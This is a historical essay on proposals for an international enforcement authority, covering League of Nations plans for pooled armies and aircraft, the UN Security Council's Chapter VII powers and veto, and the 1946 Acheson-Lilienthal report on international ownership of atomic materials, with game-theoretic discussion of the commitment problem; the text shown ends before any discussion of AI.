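# Failed plans for a world enforcement authority, from the League of Nations to the Baruch Plan and world federalism, and what an AI enforcer would change

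## The parts of an enforcement authority, and what the United Nations was given

An international enforcement authority is a body that can determine that a state has broken a security agreement and compel it to comply, by force if needed. Governments and citizens' movements proposed many such bodies between 1919, when the victors of the First World War founded the League of Nations, and the 1990s. Some wanted a pooled air force, others an agency to own the world's dangerous atomic materials, and others a world legislature with its own police. None was created as designed. The closest existing body is the Security Council of the United Nations (UN), whose powers come from the UN Charter, the treaty that some fifty states negotiated in San Francisco and signed on 26 June 1945.

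### Alliances, courts and inspectorates

Several better-known institutions do some of what an enforcement authority would do. The members of an alliance promise to defend one another, usually against outsiders, but each keeps its own army and decides for itself when the promise applies. An enforcement authority acts against its own members.

A court such as the International Court of Justice in The Hague can rule that a state has broken its obligations, but it has nobody to send if the state ignores the ruling. Under Article 94 of the United Nations Charter, if the losing state defies a judgment, the other state may turn to the Security Council, which may act if it thinks action necessary but does not have to.

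An inspectorate can detect violations, but detection is not enough to enforce an agreement. The American strategist Fred Iklé (1960) argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* that the risk of detection does not deter a government that expects the gains from cheating to outweigh the consequences. A year later he asked, "after detection—what?", and Roberts (2001) returned to the question in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*. By then the United States had joined more than 30 arms control measures, many with review conferences or inspectors, but punishment still depended on whichever states felt threatened. Roberts observed that Middle Eastern members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian states took little interest in Iraq's.

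A supranational body can bind member states without each one's consent to each decision, whereas an intergovernmental body can bind a state only by decisions that state has agreed to. The League was almost entirely intergovernmental, since its decisions needed the agreement of every member present, except on procedure and in a few special cases. *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes* (James, 2023) counts as many as 15 vetoes in the League's Council and 58 in its Assembly. Japan used its veto to block the resolution condemning its 1931 invasion of Manchuria.

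### The commitment problem

The argument for creating a body that could coerce governments, despite their obvious reasons to dislike it, starts from the commitment problem. In this problem, a deal that both sides prefer to conflict fails because one side could gain by breaking it later and cannot credibly promise not to.

Two hypothetical rival states, North and South, are each deciding whether to disarm. The figures below are invented and show only how each government ranks the outcomes, with North's score first.

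| | South disarms | South keeps its arms |
|---|---|---|
| North disarms | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| North keeps its arms | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Both governments prefer mutual disarmament (3 each) to an arms race (2 each). But each does one point better by keeping its arms, whatever the other does, so they end up in the arms race. Signing a treaty does not change these payoffs, and both governments know that whichever disarms first is exposed.

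If we add an enforcer that catches a cheat with probability *q* and imposes a penalty worth *F* points, cheating becomes a net loss on average once *q* × *F* is greater than the one point it gains. With a penalty of 2, the enforcer has to catch cheats more than half the time. With no penalty, even perfect detection does not deter cheating, which is Iklé's complaint about inspectorates. If the threat is strong enough, the enforcer may never have to carry it out.

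The best-known treatment of the commitment problem is *Rationalist Explanations for War*, by the political scientist James Fearon (1995). Fearon asks why states fight when war is so costly that there should nearly always be a settlement both sides prefer. To explain this by the absence of a world government, one has to show how the lack of an authority able to police agreements keeps states from a bargain they both want. Fearon's example is a pair of gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefers living in peace to a gunfight. Without an effective sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise not to shoot. Expecting to meet again does not solve the problem, because the one who trusts wrongly may not be alive to retaliate.

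In the formal version, two states, A and B, divide something worth 1. Let *f* be A's chance of winning a war if A strikes first, and *s* its chance if B does. A will keep the peace only if its share is larger than *f* minus A's losses from fighting. B will keep it only if A's share is smaller than *s* plus B's losses from fighting. Suppose those losses are 0.1 for each side. If striking first gives little advantage, with *f* = 0.55 and *s* = 0.45, any division that gives A between 0.45 and 0.55 will hold. If it gives a large advantage, with *f* = 0.7 and *s* = 0.3, A insists on more than 0.6 while B will leave it less than 0.4, so no division holds. Both would still prefer an even split to a war that each had an even chance of winning, but neither can trust the other not to strike first.

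A shift in power over time does similar damage. If A is growing stronger, it cannot commit now to being moderate later, and B may fight now because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. In Fearon's model, B attacks when the decline it expects is large compared with its cost of war. The condition is δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)², where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are A's chances of winning now and later, *c* is B's cost of war, and δ (between 0 and 1) is the weight a state gives to the next period compared with this one. Disarmament can cause such a shift if one side gives up its weapons before the other.

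Fearon doubted that the extreme case, in which no stable division exists, explains many real wars; European leaders did not reason that way even in July 1914. More often, a first-strike advantage narrows the set of workable deals and makes other quarrels harder to settle. States also fight because they hide their strength and resolve from each other. Fearon treats this as a separate cause of war, and a police force does not remove it. Powell (2006), however, argued that disputes over things that cannot be divided, often treated as another separate cause, are commitment problems too. If so, a reliable enforcer would help with more conflicts than Fearon's account implies.

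The larger difficulty is making the enforcer reliable. The calculation with *q* and *F* assumes an enforcer that identifies the right culprit, is strong enough and willing to hurt it, and leaves everyone else alone. A state that gives up its weapons relying on an enforcer's promise has much the same problem with the enforcer as it had with its rival. The enforcer's soldiers would also need a campaign plan, and *Strategic Problems of an International Armed Force* (1963) offered little hope of an ideal one, because the existing powers found it so hard to devise strategies for themselves.

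### The questions every design must answer

Whoever draws up an enforcement authority has to settle at least seven things.

1. Who makes the rules, and who can change them?
2. Who detects violations?
3. Who decides that a state is guilty?
4. Who supplies the force?
5. Who commands it?
6. Who pays?
7. How do states get from the present arrangement to the new one without being exposed on the way?

The need to establish guilt is easy to overlook, because in the two-state example it is obvious who cheated. The Harvard lawyer Louis Sohn, writing in *Daedalus*' *Arms Control* (1960), gave examples of how it could be disputed. Inspectors ask to enter a nuclear power plant, and the government replies that the treaty does not cover the plant, or that the inspectors have used up their annual quota of visits. They order a paramilitary unit to disband, and the government insists that it is a training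 camp for athletes. Somebody has to rule on such claims, and Sohn considered several candidates: a joint commission with equal numbers from each side (which had worked between the United States and Canada, who trusted each other), an arbitral tribunal set up for each dispute, the court in The Hague, or a new specialised court. One version had eight regional courts of three judges, none of them native to the region, and above them an appeal tribunal of three Western, three Communist and three neutral judges. The courts would also restrain the inspectors, who would need something like a warrant for any search beyond their quota.

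The answers depend on one another. Judges whom nobody obeys need soldiers to enforce their rulings, and few governments will pay for soldiers whose commander they distrust.

### What the Charter provided in 1945

The Charter's drafters settled some of these questions and postponed others. Article 2 forbids members to threaten or use force against another state's territory or independence, but the drafters gave no UN body a general power to legislate. The General Assembly, where every member has one vote, can discuss almost anything but can only make recommendations on peace and security. The Security Council was to draw up arms regulation plans, which members could accept or refuse.

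The Council holds the power. In 1945 it had five permanent members (China, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States) and six that the Assembly elected for two-year terms. An amendment raised the total from eleven to fifteen in 1965. Under Article 25, all UN members, including those without a seat on the Council, agree to carry out its decisions. The Council may investigate a dispute, but the Charter does not provide for a standing inspectorate.

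Chapter VII (Articles 39 to 51) sets out enforcement in steps. Under Article 39, the Security Council determines whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The Council, which is made up of governments rather than judges, therefore finds the facts, gives the verdict and chooses the penalty. It may first call for provisional measures, such as a halt to the fighting (Article 40). It may then order members to cut trade, transport, communications and diplomatic relations (Article 41). If it considers these measures inadequate, or they have already failed, it may use air, sea or land forces (Article 42).

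The members were to supply those forces. In Article 43, every member agreed to provide troops, assistance and rights of passage when the Council called for them, on terms to be set in special agreements covering the forces' numbers, types, readiness and location. No state ever signed such an agreement, according to *Article 43*, part of the United Nations' running record of Charter practice. Article 45 also required members to keep national air contingents ready for urgent action. Under Article 44, a state without a seat on the Council could take part in decisions about the use of its own troops.

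The drafters created a Military Staff Committee of the five permanent members' chiefs of staff and gave it "strategic direction" of the forces. Command in the field was to "be worked out subsequently". The Assembly divides the organisation's expenses among the members, and a member two years behind with its payments loses its Assembly vote. Chapter VII itself has no rule about paying for a military campaign.

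The drafters planned for a transition. Until enough Article 43 agreements were in force, Article 106 left the five great powers to consult one another about joint action on the UN's behalf. Article 51 preserved each state's right to defend itself, alone or with allies, until the Council had taken the necessary measures, so if the Council never acts, states must rely on their own armies and alliances.

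### The veto

All of this is subject to the voting rules in Article 27. In 1945 a Council decision needed seven of eleven votes, and on anything other than procedure those seven had to include all five permanent members. This gave each permanent member the power to block a substantive decision, known as the veto, although the Charter doesn't use that word.

James shows that the leaders of all the great powers wanted a veto, although a common version of the story has Stalin forcing it on reluctant Americans. The Americans wanted one partly because the US Senate would not accept a body able to send Americans to war without American agreement. The powers disagreed over the narrower question of whether a great power should have to abstain when it was itself a party to the dispute. The American, British and Chinese governments at first thought it should. The Soviet ambassador, Andrei Gromyko,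 refused on 13 September 1944, during talks at Dumbarton Oaks in Washington, and the talks ended without a voting rule. By January 1945 Roosevelt was himself worried that a quarrel between the United States and Mexico might come before the Council and the United States would have no vote. At Yalta in February the three leaders agreed on a compromise under which parties to a dispute must abstain when the Council deals with peaceful settlement, under Chapter VI, but may vote when it deals with enforcement, under Chapter VII.

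At San Francisco the smaller states objected to the voting formula, and the sponsoring governments defended it in a joint statement. They argued that the League had given every member of its Council a veto, so the new rule only took vetoes away. They also argued that even an investigation could begin a chain of events ending in enforcement, so the veto had to apply from the investigation onwards. The argument that carried most weight was that the great powers would have to do most of the enforcing, and could not be expected to accept that duty when they had opposed the decision. The sponsors added that the veto would also apply to disputes over whether a question was procedural.

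The Council relaxed the rule in one respect. The Soviet delegate boycotted the Council from January to August 1950 over who should represent China, and in his absence it passed resolutions on the attack on South Korea. The Soviet Union called them illegal, but the other members replied that staying away was not the same as voting no. The duty of parties to a dispute to abstain was weak even under Chapter VI. In 1951 Egypt argued that five Council members that had complained about its restrictions on Suez Canal shipping were parties to that dispute and should not vote on it. The five replied that the Council was not a court, and they voted.

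So the Council is supranational for most of the world, but intergovernmental for its five permanent members. On paper, it can act as an enforcer between two small countries that distrust each other. It could not do this for the United States and the Soviet Union, whose arms race most of the later planners had in mind, because either could veto a finding against itself. The other members cannot vote to remove the veto, because Article 108 requires all five permanent members to ratify any amendment to the Charter.

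### The proposals

The main attempts to build something stronger, before the Charter and after it, were these:

- 1919 to 1934: plans for pooled armies and aircraft under the League of Nations.
- 1940s and 1950s: the world federalist movement's model constitutions, with world law and an elected legislature.
- 1946: the Acheson-Lilienthal report, an American scheme for international ownership of dangerous atomic materials, and the Baruch Plan, the proposal that the United States took to the UN that June.
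- 1946 to 1948: the negotiations over national contingents under Article 43.
- 1948 onwards: proposals for soldiers whom the UN would recruit itself.
- 1950 to 1954: the European Defence Community, a merged army for six Western European allies.
- 1960: the Soviet "troika" proposal to replace the UN Secretary-General with three officials.
- 1961 and 1962: American and Soviet plans for general and complete disarmament, with an international peace force to keep order afterwards.

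## Pooled armies and aircraft: League of Nations plans, 1919 to 1934

France asked for an armed League early in 1919, while a commission of the victorious governments was drafting the League's founding treaty, the Covenant, in Paris. President Woodrow Wilson's doctor noted in *Cary T. Grayson Diary* (Grayson, 1919) on 11 February that the French wanted a permanent international army and navy under the League's executive committee. Their chief spokesman was Léon Bourgeois, a former prime minister.

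Florence Wilson's *Documentary History of the Treaty of Peace* reproduces the French amendments. The commission rejected the broadest, which would have put troops and armaments under international control and had the League fix the conditions for a permanent international force. The French also asked for a permanent body, in effect a general staff without an army, to prepare military and naval measures in advance and make them "immediately operative in all cases of emergency". The British delegate, Lord Robert Cecil, conceded a weaker version in Article 9, a commission that advised the League's Council on military questions but could not initiate anything itself. The French pressed their own text until the peace conference rejected it on 28 April.

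Cecil objected on principle, saying in another of the commission's debates that the League should not be able to command a state's soldiers without that state's consent. The Americans faced a constitutional difficulty. If an aggressor struck, the President could present the facts to Congress, but Congress would decide whether to use American forces. Wertheim adds in *The League of Nations* that the League's British and American designers distrusted legalistic schemes in general because they thought artificial machinery would stifle the growth of a common international consciousness.

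The Covenant therefore compelled members to do very little. Under Article 16, members were to cut off trade with a state that went to war in breach of its promises, but the Council could only recommend what troops each government should send. The article did not cover breaches of arms limits, because the British had opposed a French attempt to include them. Another clause left members free to act as they saw fit whenever the Council was not unanimous. Bourgeois remarked that the whole idea of obligation had disappeared and that states would have to make separate alliances, and France later made several.

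### The Tardieu proposals of February 1932

Governments tried and failed twice in the 1920s to strengthen the Covenant. The next chance came in February 1932, when the League's disarmament conference met in Geneva. Most delegations expected to work from a draft convention that had taken six years to prepare and left the numbers blank. André Tardieu, the French war minister, presented his own scheme before the general debate had started.

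France set out the scheme in the League of Nations' *Proposals of the French Delegation* (1932). It sorted weapons mainly by size but gave most of the limits as letters, which experts were to help replace with numbers later. Aircraft weights are unladen.

| Weapon | Who could have it |
|---|---|
| Military aeroplanes up to *z* tons | Any state, in all circumstances |
| Military aeroplanes from *z* to *y* tons | Only states that promised to lend them to the League, under permanent League inspection |
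| Military aeroplanes above *y* tons | The League alone; existing owners would hand theirs over |
| Civil aeroplanes above *x* tons | An international air transport service under the League |
| Heavy long-range artillery, capital ships above 10,000 tons or with guns above 8 inches, submarines above *n* tons | Only states that promised to lend them to the League |

States had to lend these weapons when the League took common action under Article 16. The plan prohibited bombing beyond a certain distance from the front line, and it made a large exception for any country that suffered such an attack. That country could immediately use everything it had, including the aircraft it had earmarked for the League, as long as it notified the League. Similar terms covered guns and ships. Tardieu considered it inadmissible to ask a country under air attack to hold back. But the earmarked weapons stayed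 with their owners, and each owner judged when the exception applied, so a government could keep its bombers for its own use just by reporting an air raid.

Tardieu also proposed an international police force, always available and free to cross borders, that would occupy areas where war threatened and help League commissioners on the spot. Each state would supply a contingent and the League would arrange the command. France offered a mixed brigade, a light naval division and a group of reconnaissance and fighter aircraft.

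A heavier force would aid a state under attack, and a government would have to contribute more the closer it was to the fighting. For a war outside Europe, France promised roughly what it had offered the police force, plus munitions and land weapons without crews. For a war in Europe, it promised a full army division, a naval division, aircraft, and land weapons with crews. It would send further forces, in numbers to be agreed with the League, if the aggressor bordered on France. These promises would take effect only once the forces on offer reached a minimum total and the main powers were contributing in fair proportion. Every signatory also had to ratify the scheme before any of it took effect.

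Tardieu said much less about who would judge, and he did not specify who would order the brigades and bombers into action, or by what vote. He listed the political measures without which the scheme would be "ineffective and even unthinkable", including compulsory arbitration, a definition of the aggressor and some guarantee that whoever controlled the force would decide quickly. He reserved the right to make concrete proposals on these later.

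### Bombers and airliners

Most British interest was in the pooled aircraft. Holman (2010), in *World police for world peace*, traces this to the theory of the knock-out blow, which held that hundreds or thousands of bombers, attacking cities without warning, could break civilian morale and force a government to surrender within days or weeks. P. R. C. Groves, a retired brigadier-general who had represented Britain on air questions at the League, popularised the theory in *The Times* in 1922. On 10 November 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister, told the House of Commons that "the bomber will always get through", and that the only defence was to kill more women and children more quickly than the enemy did.

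If the theory was right, an enforcer whose troops took weeks to gather would arrive after the war was over. It would need aircraft at the ready, though not many if nobody else had any. The psychologist William McDougall wrote in 1927 that no nation would attempt to resist the only air force in existence. The theory had wide support on both left and right in the early 1930s, but the Second World War showed that aircraft alone did not bring victory.

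Airliners were the obstacle to such a monopoly. France explained the problem in April 1932, in the League of Nations' *Memorandum Relating to the French Delegation's Proposals* (1932): putting weapons on a civil aircraft was enough to turn it into a military one. If states gave up their bombers, the country with the most large airliners would have the strongest bomber force, and every air ministry would have to keep pace with its neighbours' airlines. Groves had drawn a different moral ten years earlier, when he urged Britain to subsidise its airlines so as to have a bomber fleet in reserve. (The difficulty came back in 1946 with atomic plants, which could serve industry or make explosives.)

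The French solution was to let only international bodies own large transport aircraft. These "International Air Transport Unions" would register the aircraft, license the crews and plan the routes, which they would grant to international companies with pilots from all the member states. One union would cover at least the whole of Europe. Factories in different countries would share the orders for new aircraft. The League could requisition the fleet at any time, and governments would promise never to seize it. Smaller civil aircraft would stay under national control, although the French conceded that they might have to limit engine power as well as weight.

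According to the memorandum, all the difficulties could "easily be surmounted", but it left the problem of location unsolved. States would still own the airfields, and ground staff could be local people. A government preparing for war would have foreign-owned airliners parked on its soil, and only its promise would stop it from taking them.

Other governments disliked the idea of losing their airlines. Harold Balfour, a Conservative MP, argued that Britain could not surrender its right to develop civil aviation for its own requirements. Yet in November 1932 the British government proposed to abolish military aircraft in principle, by stages, as the New Zealand Herald reported in *Nations' Arms* (1932). J. M. Spaight, a former Air Ministry official, wrote with some alarm in *World Air Police*, during the Second World War, that the difficulty of controlling civil aviation had been the obstacle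 to abolition, and that if the delegates had overcome it Britain might have had no air force in 1940.

### The second French plan

By then France had a centre-left government, and Joseph Paul-Boncour had replaced Tardieu as war minister. His plan of 14 November 1932, printed in the League of Nations' *Memorandum by the French Delegation* (1932), supplied many of the details Tardieu had left out, though mainly for continental Europe. The League's Council would need only to establish that foreign forces had attacked or invaded a member's territory to order assistance. It would decide by majority, so a single Council member could no longer block action within the European group. The Council would appoint a commission in each country, drawn from the foreign diplomats and military attachés already posted there, to establish the facts. Any state that felt threatened could demand an investigation.

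Continental armies would shrink to short-service forces without powerful tanks or artillery. Each state would keep a few units of longer-serving soldiers permanently at the League's disposal, armed with the weapons its main army had given up. Each country would also store further heavy weapons under international supervision. Inspectors would check compliance at least once a year. Paul-Boncour kept Tardieu's exception for self-defence, so a state under attack would regain the units and the stored weapons.

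In the air, states would abolish bombing and bombers, and a European Air Transport Union would manage the airlines. National air forces would lend specialised units to the League. France also repeated a more ambitious suggestion of an "organically international air force" that the League would own and maintain permanently. This force would take over the surrendered bombers and recruit volunteers directly, with a quota for each nationality.

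### The campaign in Britain

According to Holman, enthusiasm for the air force extended well beyond the British left, although the government did not share it. The most persistent campaigner was David Davies, a philanthropist and former Liberal MP. He set up the New Commonwealth society in 1932 to promote an international police force, and Winston Churchill became president of its British section in 1936. The Labour Party's 1935 manifesto promised to propose abolishing national air forces and creating an international air police.

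David Davies wanted the force to have a single command and to be stronger than any possible enemy, including states outside the League. It would protect only states that contributed to it and would stay out of their domestic affairs. He also insisted that it include both armies and navies, so that no country would lose a large navy while another kept a large army.

The academic Philip Noel Baker worked out the practical details in 1934. He wanted a single corps that the League would recruit, equip and pay, initially with a thousand aircraft. It would cost at most £20 million a year, about a fifth of what Europe was spending on national air forces. Its chief of staff would come from a small country, since no great power would trust a rival's officer. Its bases would be in countries such as Sweden and Spain, where no powerful government could seize the aircraft. The aircraft would be fighters,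 because once national air forces were gone they would only have to fight converted airliners. They could also attack the airfields those airliners used for raids.

That plan depended on everyone disarming. By 1937 it was clear that Germany and Italy would not join, and L. E. O. Charlton, a retired air commodore, calculated that the force would need about 3,000 aircraft to be a third larger than the biggest national air force. He was also willing to have it bomb ports and dams, whereas Noel Baker would have bombed cities only as a last resort, with the world's civil aircraft. The pacifist Helena Swanwick objected that the force would probably arrive too late to do anything except devastate the aggressor's population, and that the threat of the force might tempt a government to attack before the League ruled against it.

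Spaight objected in those years on constitutional grounds, because he thought that no nation would let the League decide questions of war and peace, and that Europe at least would have to federate before it could have a common air force. In *World Air Police* he still expected the United States and the Soviet Union to refuse an integrated force, and he preferred one made up of national contingents.

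### Why the plans failed

Few governments supported the air police. The Liberal MP Geoffrey Mander asked in Parliament which states had backed it when the conference's Air Committee discussed it early in 1933. The foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, replied on 20 December that only eight of the committee's twenty members had spoken (Hansard, 1933). France was in favour and Belgium "comparatively favourable", while Britain, the Netherlands, India, Norway, Germany and Yugoslavia had expressed doubts without committing themselves. The United States, the Soviet Union, Italy and Japan were among the twelve that had not spoken. Simon's government was hardly neutral, and one campaigner, Jonathan Griffin, accused it of falsely claiming that other nations would reject international control of aviation. Even so, the silence of twelve delegations gives little reason to think that support was much wider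 than Simon reported.

Britain had settled its position before the conference. On 15 December 1931 the Cabinet decided to give no guarantees in Europe beyond those of the 1925 Locarno treaties, which covered Germany's western borders. The United States offered to consult if a state broke the Pact of Paris, the 1928 treaty renouncing war, and in May 1933 added that it would not obstruct European sanctions. *France and the World Disarmament Conference of 1932-34* (Davies 2004) explains why these commitments were not enough for France. In 1919 France had dropped its demand for a permanent occupation of the Rhineland in return for a British and American promise of help against Germany. The US Senate refused to ratify the American promise, and Britain then withdrew its own.

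T. R. Davies argues that by November 1932 France was asking the two countries only to consult. The French text asked for somewhat more, since every power at the conference would also have had to cut off trade and finance with an aggressor. Neither country would have had to lend the League troops under the European arrangement, but the plan still failed. In March 1933 Britain answered with the League of Nations' *Draft Convention* (1933), which copied almost word for word the French sentence declaring any war in breach of the Pact a matter of interest to all, but left out the continental assistance pact.

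Germany objected that the Treaty of Versailles denied it the heavy weapons its neighbours kept, and its delegates demanded equal rights. Tardieu's scheme offered them little, because France intended to keep the Versailles limits. States with bombers and heavy guns would lend them to the League, and Germany would have none to lend. Germany left the conference in July 1932 and was still absent when Paul-Boncour presented his plan, which did offer a form of equality. It came back after Britain, France and the United States accepted the principle of equality that December, but Hitler was chancellor by the time the conference reconvened. He withdrew Germany for good on 14 October 1933.

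There is also good evidence that Tardieu's offer was not serious. Louis Aubert, who helped to devise it, wrote privately in January 1932 that common action against aggressors was "unreal" and that the plan was "real as a tactic". The evidence that Paul-Boncour was insincere is weaker. His advisers did worry that the world would blame France if the conference failed, but he went ahead over the protests of his military chiefs, who thought the plan would leave the country defenceless. A government interested only in appearances could have proposed something that seemed less dangerous to them.

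The refusal to make standing commitments probably did the most damage to the idea of a League force. Doubts about Tardieu cannot explain why the second plan failed, and Germany's walkout in October 1933 came too late to be the main cause. France had already given up on pooled forces by that June, when a new prime minister, Édouard Daladier, agreed to work from the British draft if inspectors could first test the system for four years. The walkout ended the remaining hopes for an agreement on arms limits and inspection. When Mander asked in December whether the police proposals were still before the conference in any form, Simon said he would need notice of the question.

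### The Saar, 1934 to 1935

The League did send an international force to the Saar in December 1934, six months after the conference adjourned for the last time. The Treaty of Versailles had placed this coal-mining territory on the Franco-German border under a League commission for fifteen years, after which its inhabitants would choose between Germany, France and continued League rule. The League feared violence as the vote approached, so about 3,300 British, Italian, Swedish and Dutch soldiers moved in under a British general. On 13 January 1935, just over 90 per cent of voters chose Germany. The troops had left by the end of February without having to fight.

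This was close to the police force Tardieu had described, with national contingents occupying a place where trouble threatened. It had advantages that no general scheme could guarantee. France and Germany both agreed to it, although Germany had announced its withdrawal from the League, and neither supplied troops. Its mission had an end date, and nobody had to find a state guilty of anything. If Germany had objected, the 3,300 soldiers could not have kept its army out.

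## International ownership of atomic materials: the Acheson-Lilienthal report

French planners had found in 1932 that a country with airliners could soon have bombers. Atomic energy raised the same difficulty in 1946, because a plant that could supply electricity could also supply explosives. The United States, Britain and Canada had promised in November 1945 to seek international control, and the new UN set up an Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946 to work out how. Dean Acheson, the American under secretary of state, chaired a committee to prepare his government's position. The committee appointed five consultants, led by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power and development agency. The other four were the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, and executives from New Jersey Bell Telephone, Monsanto and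 General Electric.

The consultants worked on almost nothing else for seven weeks. On 16 March they set out their plan in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which the State Department published later that month as a basis for discussion, not as policy. It soon became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, although *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) names Oppenheimer as its main author.

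### The case against relying on inspection

The consultants unanimously gave up the obvious scheme they had started with, in which every state would promise not to make bombs and would admit inspectors to check.

Their first reason was technical. An atomic bomb needs either uranium-235, which a separation plant concentrates from natural uranium, or plutonium, which a reactor makes from uranium while producing heat that can generate electricity. A power programme and a bomb programme therefore share most of their mines, refineries and plants. A national reactor producing plutonium is not illegal in itself, so inspectors have to keep establishing what the government intends to do with the plutonium for as long as the reactor runs.

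This would take many inspectors. Barnard and colleagues cited an estimate of 300 for a single diffusion plant, one type of plant that separates uranium-235. The inspectors would have to check people as well as meters, and keep track of where scientists and probably students were working. The consultants expected Americans to find such monitoring as obnoxious as anyone else would.

National rivalry would also continue. Governments would still compete for uranium and build plants partly for their military value. Each would suspect the others of secret work, which would give it a reason to begin its own. The commitment problem would remain even with inspectors, because governments would still have the means to cheat and would still fear that others would cheat first.

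The last argument was that an agency limited to policing would lack capable inspectors. Its staff would fall behind the engineers they policed, and a government bent on evasion would hide the discoveries that made evasion possible. "One cannot look intelligently for a factory" whose working principle one has never heard of, the consultants wrote. Good scientists would have little wish to spend their careers auditing other people's work, and the consultants thought the agency might instead attract the sort of man who had joined the Prohibition squads.

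These arguments do not all support the same remedy. If the problem is that inspectors know too little, giving them their own laboratories would be enough. Only the overlap between producing atomic power and making bombs, and the resulting rivalry, are reasons to take the plants away from governments. Later events support the point about overlap. Summerscales recounts that several countries, including India and Pakistan, received foreign help with civil atomic energy from the 1950s onwards and then built weapons.

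### Dangerous and safe activities

The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority, under the UN, that would carry out every dangerous activity itself and license governments and companies to do the rest. The scheme depended on uranium being the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium can be turned into an explosive too, but only with a fair amount of uranium, so whoever controlled the world's uranium would control atomic energy.

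An activity counted as dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing plutonium or uranium-235 in sufficient quantity and purity, and turning these into a weapon. That covered prospecting, mining, refining, enrichment (raising the share of uranium-235), plutonium production and research on explosives. Safe activities included the use of radioactive tracers in medicine and science, and small research reactors. With less confidence, the consultants also classed large power reactors as safe if they ran on denatured fuel. The Authority would denature the fuel by mixing in another isotope of the same element, which would spoil it as an explosive but not as a source of heat. Because new discoveries would shift the boundary between safe and dangerous, the Authority would have to keep re-examining it.

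*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed leaving some activities, including safe reactors, to governments. The consultants thought a complete monopoly by the Authority "would be hard to live under" and would revive some of the suspicion and deceit they expected from inspection. Even so, the Authority would own about half of the world's atomic power, because each kilowatt from a safe reactor would require about one more from the dangerous plants that made its fuel.

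The chapter on the Authority's functions in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* makes it possible to follow uranium from the ground to a reactor.

| Stage | Who holds the uranium | What the national government does |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit | The Authority, as owner or leaseholder | Admits the Authority's geologists |
| Mine and refinery | The Authority | Has no part in operations |
| Stockpile | The Authority | Has no part in operations |
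| Separation plant or plutonium reactor | The Authority | Takes the by-product electricity or steam |
| Denaturing | The Authority | Has no part in operations |
| Licensed reactor | The reactor's operator, on lease from the Authority | Obtains the licence and lease; it or a private body runs the reactor |

The Authority would still own the uranium while a reactor was using it to produce electricity for a national grid. It would approve each licensed reactor's design and make sure that nobody could secretly add fresh uranium or thorium, which the reactor would turn into new explosive material. Its engineers would visit power reactors often, mainly to give technical advice, and these visits would also serve as inspections. Operators would have to keep returning to the Authority for more fuel as their reactors used it up.

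### How ownership was meant to give security

Under this arrangement, a government would break the agreement just by opening a uranium mine, which Barnard and colleagues called a "red light". Nobody would have to prove what the ore was for. The same applied to a national enrichment plant or plutonium reactor. This would avoid many of the disputes over guilt that Louis Sohn later worried about, in which a government admits that a building exists but argues about its purpose.

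The consultants accepted that a state might still conceal one mine or one building, but they thought nobody could hide a whole programme, from ore to bombs in threatening numbers, because it involved so many large and unusual undertakings. If the Authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it could take its evidence to the International Court, which could then request access. The consultants did not specify what would happen if the state refused.

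A government could also seize the Authority's plants. The consultants did not expect the Authority to defend them, since a UN guard could offer little more than token resistance to the host country's army. They relied instead on the Authority's charter, which would spread plants and stockpiles among nations so that none had an advantage. If one government seized the plants on its soil, others would have similar plants on theirs. In 1946, by contrast, the big plants at Hanford and Oak Ridge and the laboratory at Los Alamos were all in the United States, and other countries had only American goodwill to protect them.

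The seizure would also give warning. According to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the seizing government would need a year or more to make enough bombs to affect the outcome of a war. The Authority could lengthen the delay by keeping its stocks small and denatured.

This was a better safeguard against seizure than the French had found for their international airliners, which a host government could have taken and used as bombers almost at once. But to create the balance, the Authority would have had to build plants capable of making bomb material in countries that had none. If the agreement then collapsed, several governments would have entered an arms race on roughly equal terms, whereas in 1946 only the United States was equipped for one. The consultants accepted this because they expected the American monopoly to end within five to twenty years anyway. A country without a plant would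 have had to depend on the others to respond to a seizure.

### What happens after the warning

The plan did not provide for punishment, perhaps for two reasons. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, traces the omission to how the consultants saw their role. James Conant, a member of Acheson's committee, had told them that sanctions were a matter for the Security Council, and one of the five consultants thought it presumptuous for technical advisers to comment on sanctions. According to OSTI's *international control*, a US Energy Department history, the consultants left out punishment because they did not want to propose terms that suggested mistrust of the Soviet Union.

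In private, the report's drafters assumed that a violation would probably mean war. Wu quotes a scenario from the drafting in which the ruler of an imaginary Ruritania decides to strip the denaturant out of his reactor fuel. His soldiers remove the Authority's staff and take over the factory. He needs about a year to make a bomb. Meanwhile, the other member states, unable to find out what has happened to their inspectors, attack him with conventional weapons, bombing the plant first.

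Ruritania is an easy case because it is small. If the United States or the Soviet Union had seized a plant, the others would have had to decide within a year whether to start another world war. The consultants hoped that a vivid enough signal would move the public to support action, but Japan's invasion of Manchuria in 1931 had been vivid too, and the League failed to stop it. In the earlier calculation, the plan would have greatly raised *q*, the chance of catching a cheat, but it left *F*, the penalty, for governments to decide at the time. Lilienthal himself granted that the plan was only a warning device.

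The consultants were also vague about who would govern the Authority. They suggested that the Security Council might oversee it, much as committees of Congress oversee American agencies, but according to *The Manhattan Project* they deliberately avoided the subject of the veto. They did not say who would make the final decision to move an activity from the safe list to the dangerous one, or how the Authority would pay for the mines it took over. Bernard Baruch, whom President Truman chose to present the American proposal at the UN, thought the plan's greatest fault was its lack of penalties, and he added them.

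### Denatured fuel and scarce uranium

Denaturing attracted a lot of public attention, and some people thought it made atomic fuel harmless. General Leslie Groves, the head of the wartime bomb project, called a group of its scientists together to correct this misunderstanding. Twelve of them, including Oppenheimer and Monsanto's Charles Thomas, who were both on Lilienthal's board, signed a statement dated 9 April 1946, which appears in the Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946).

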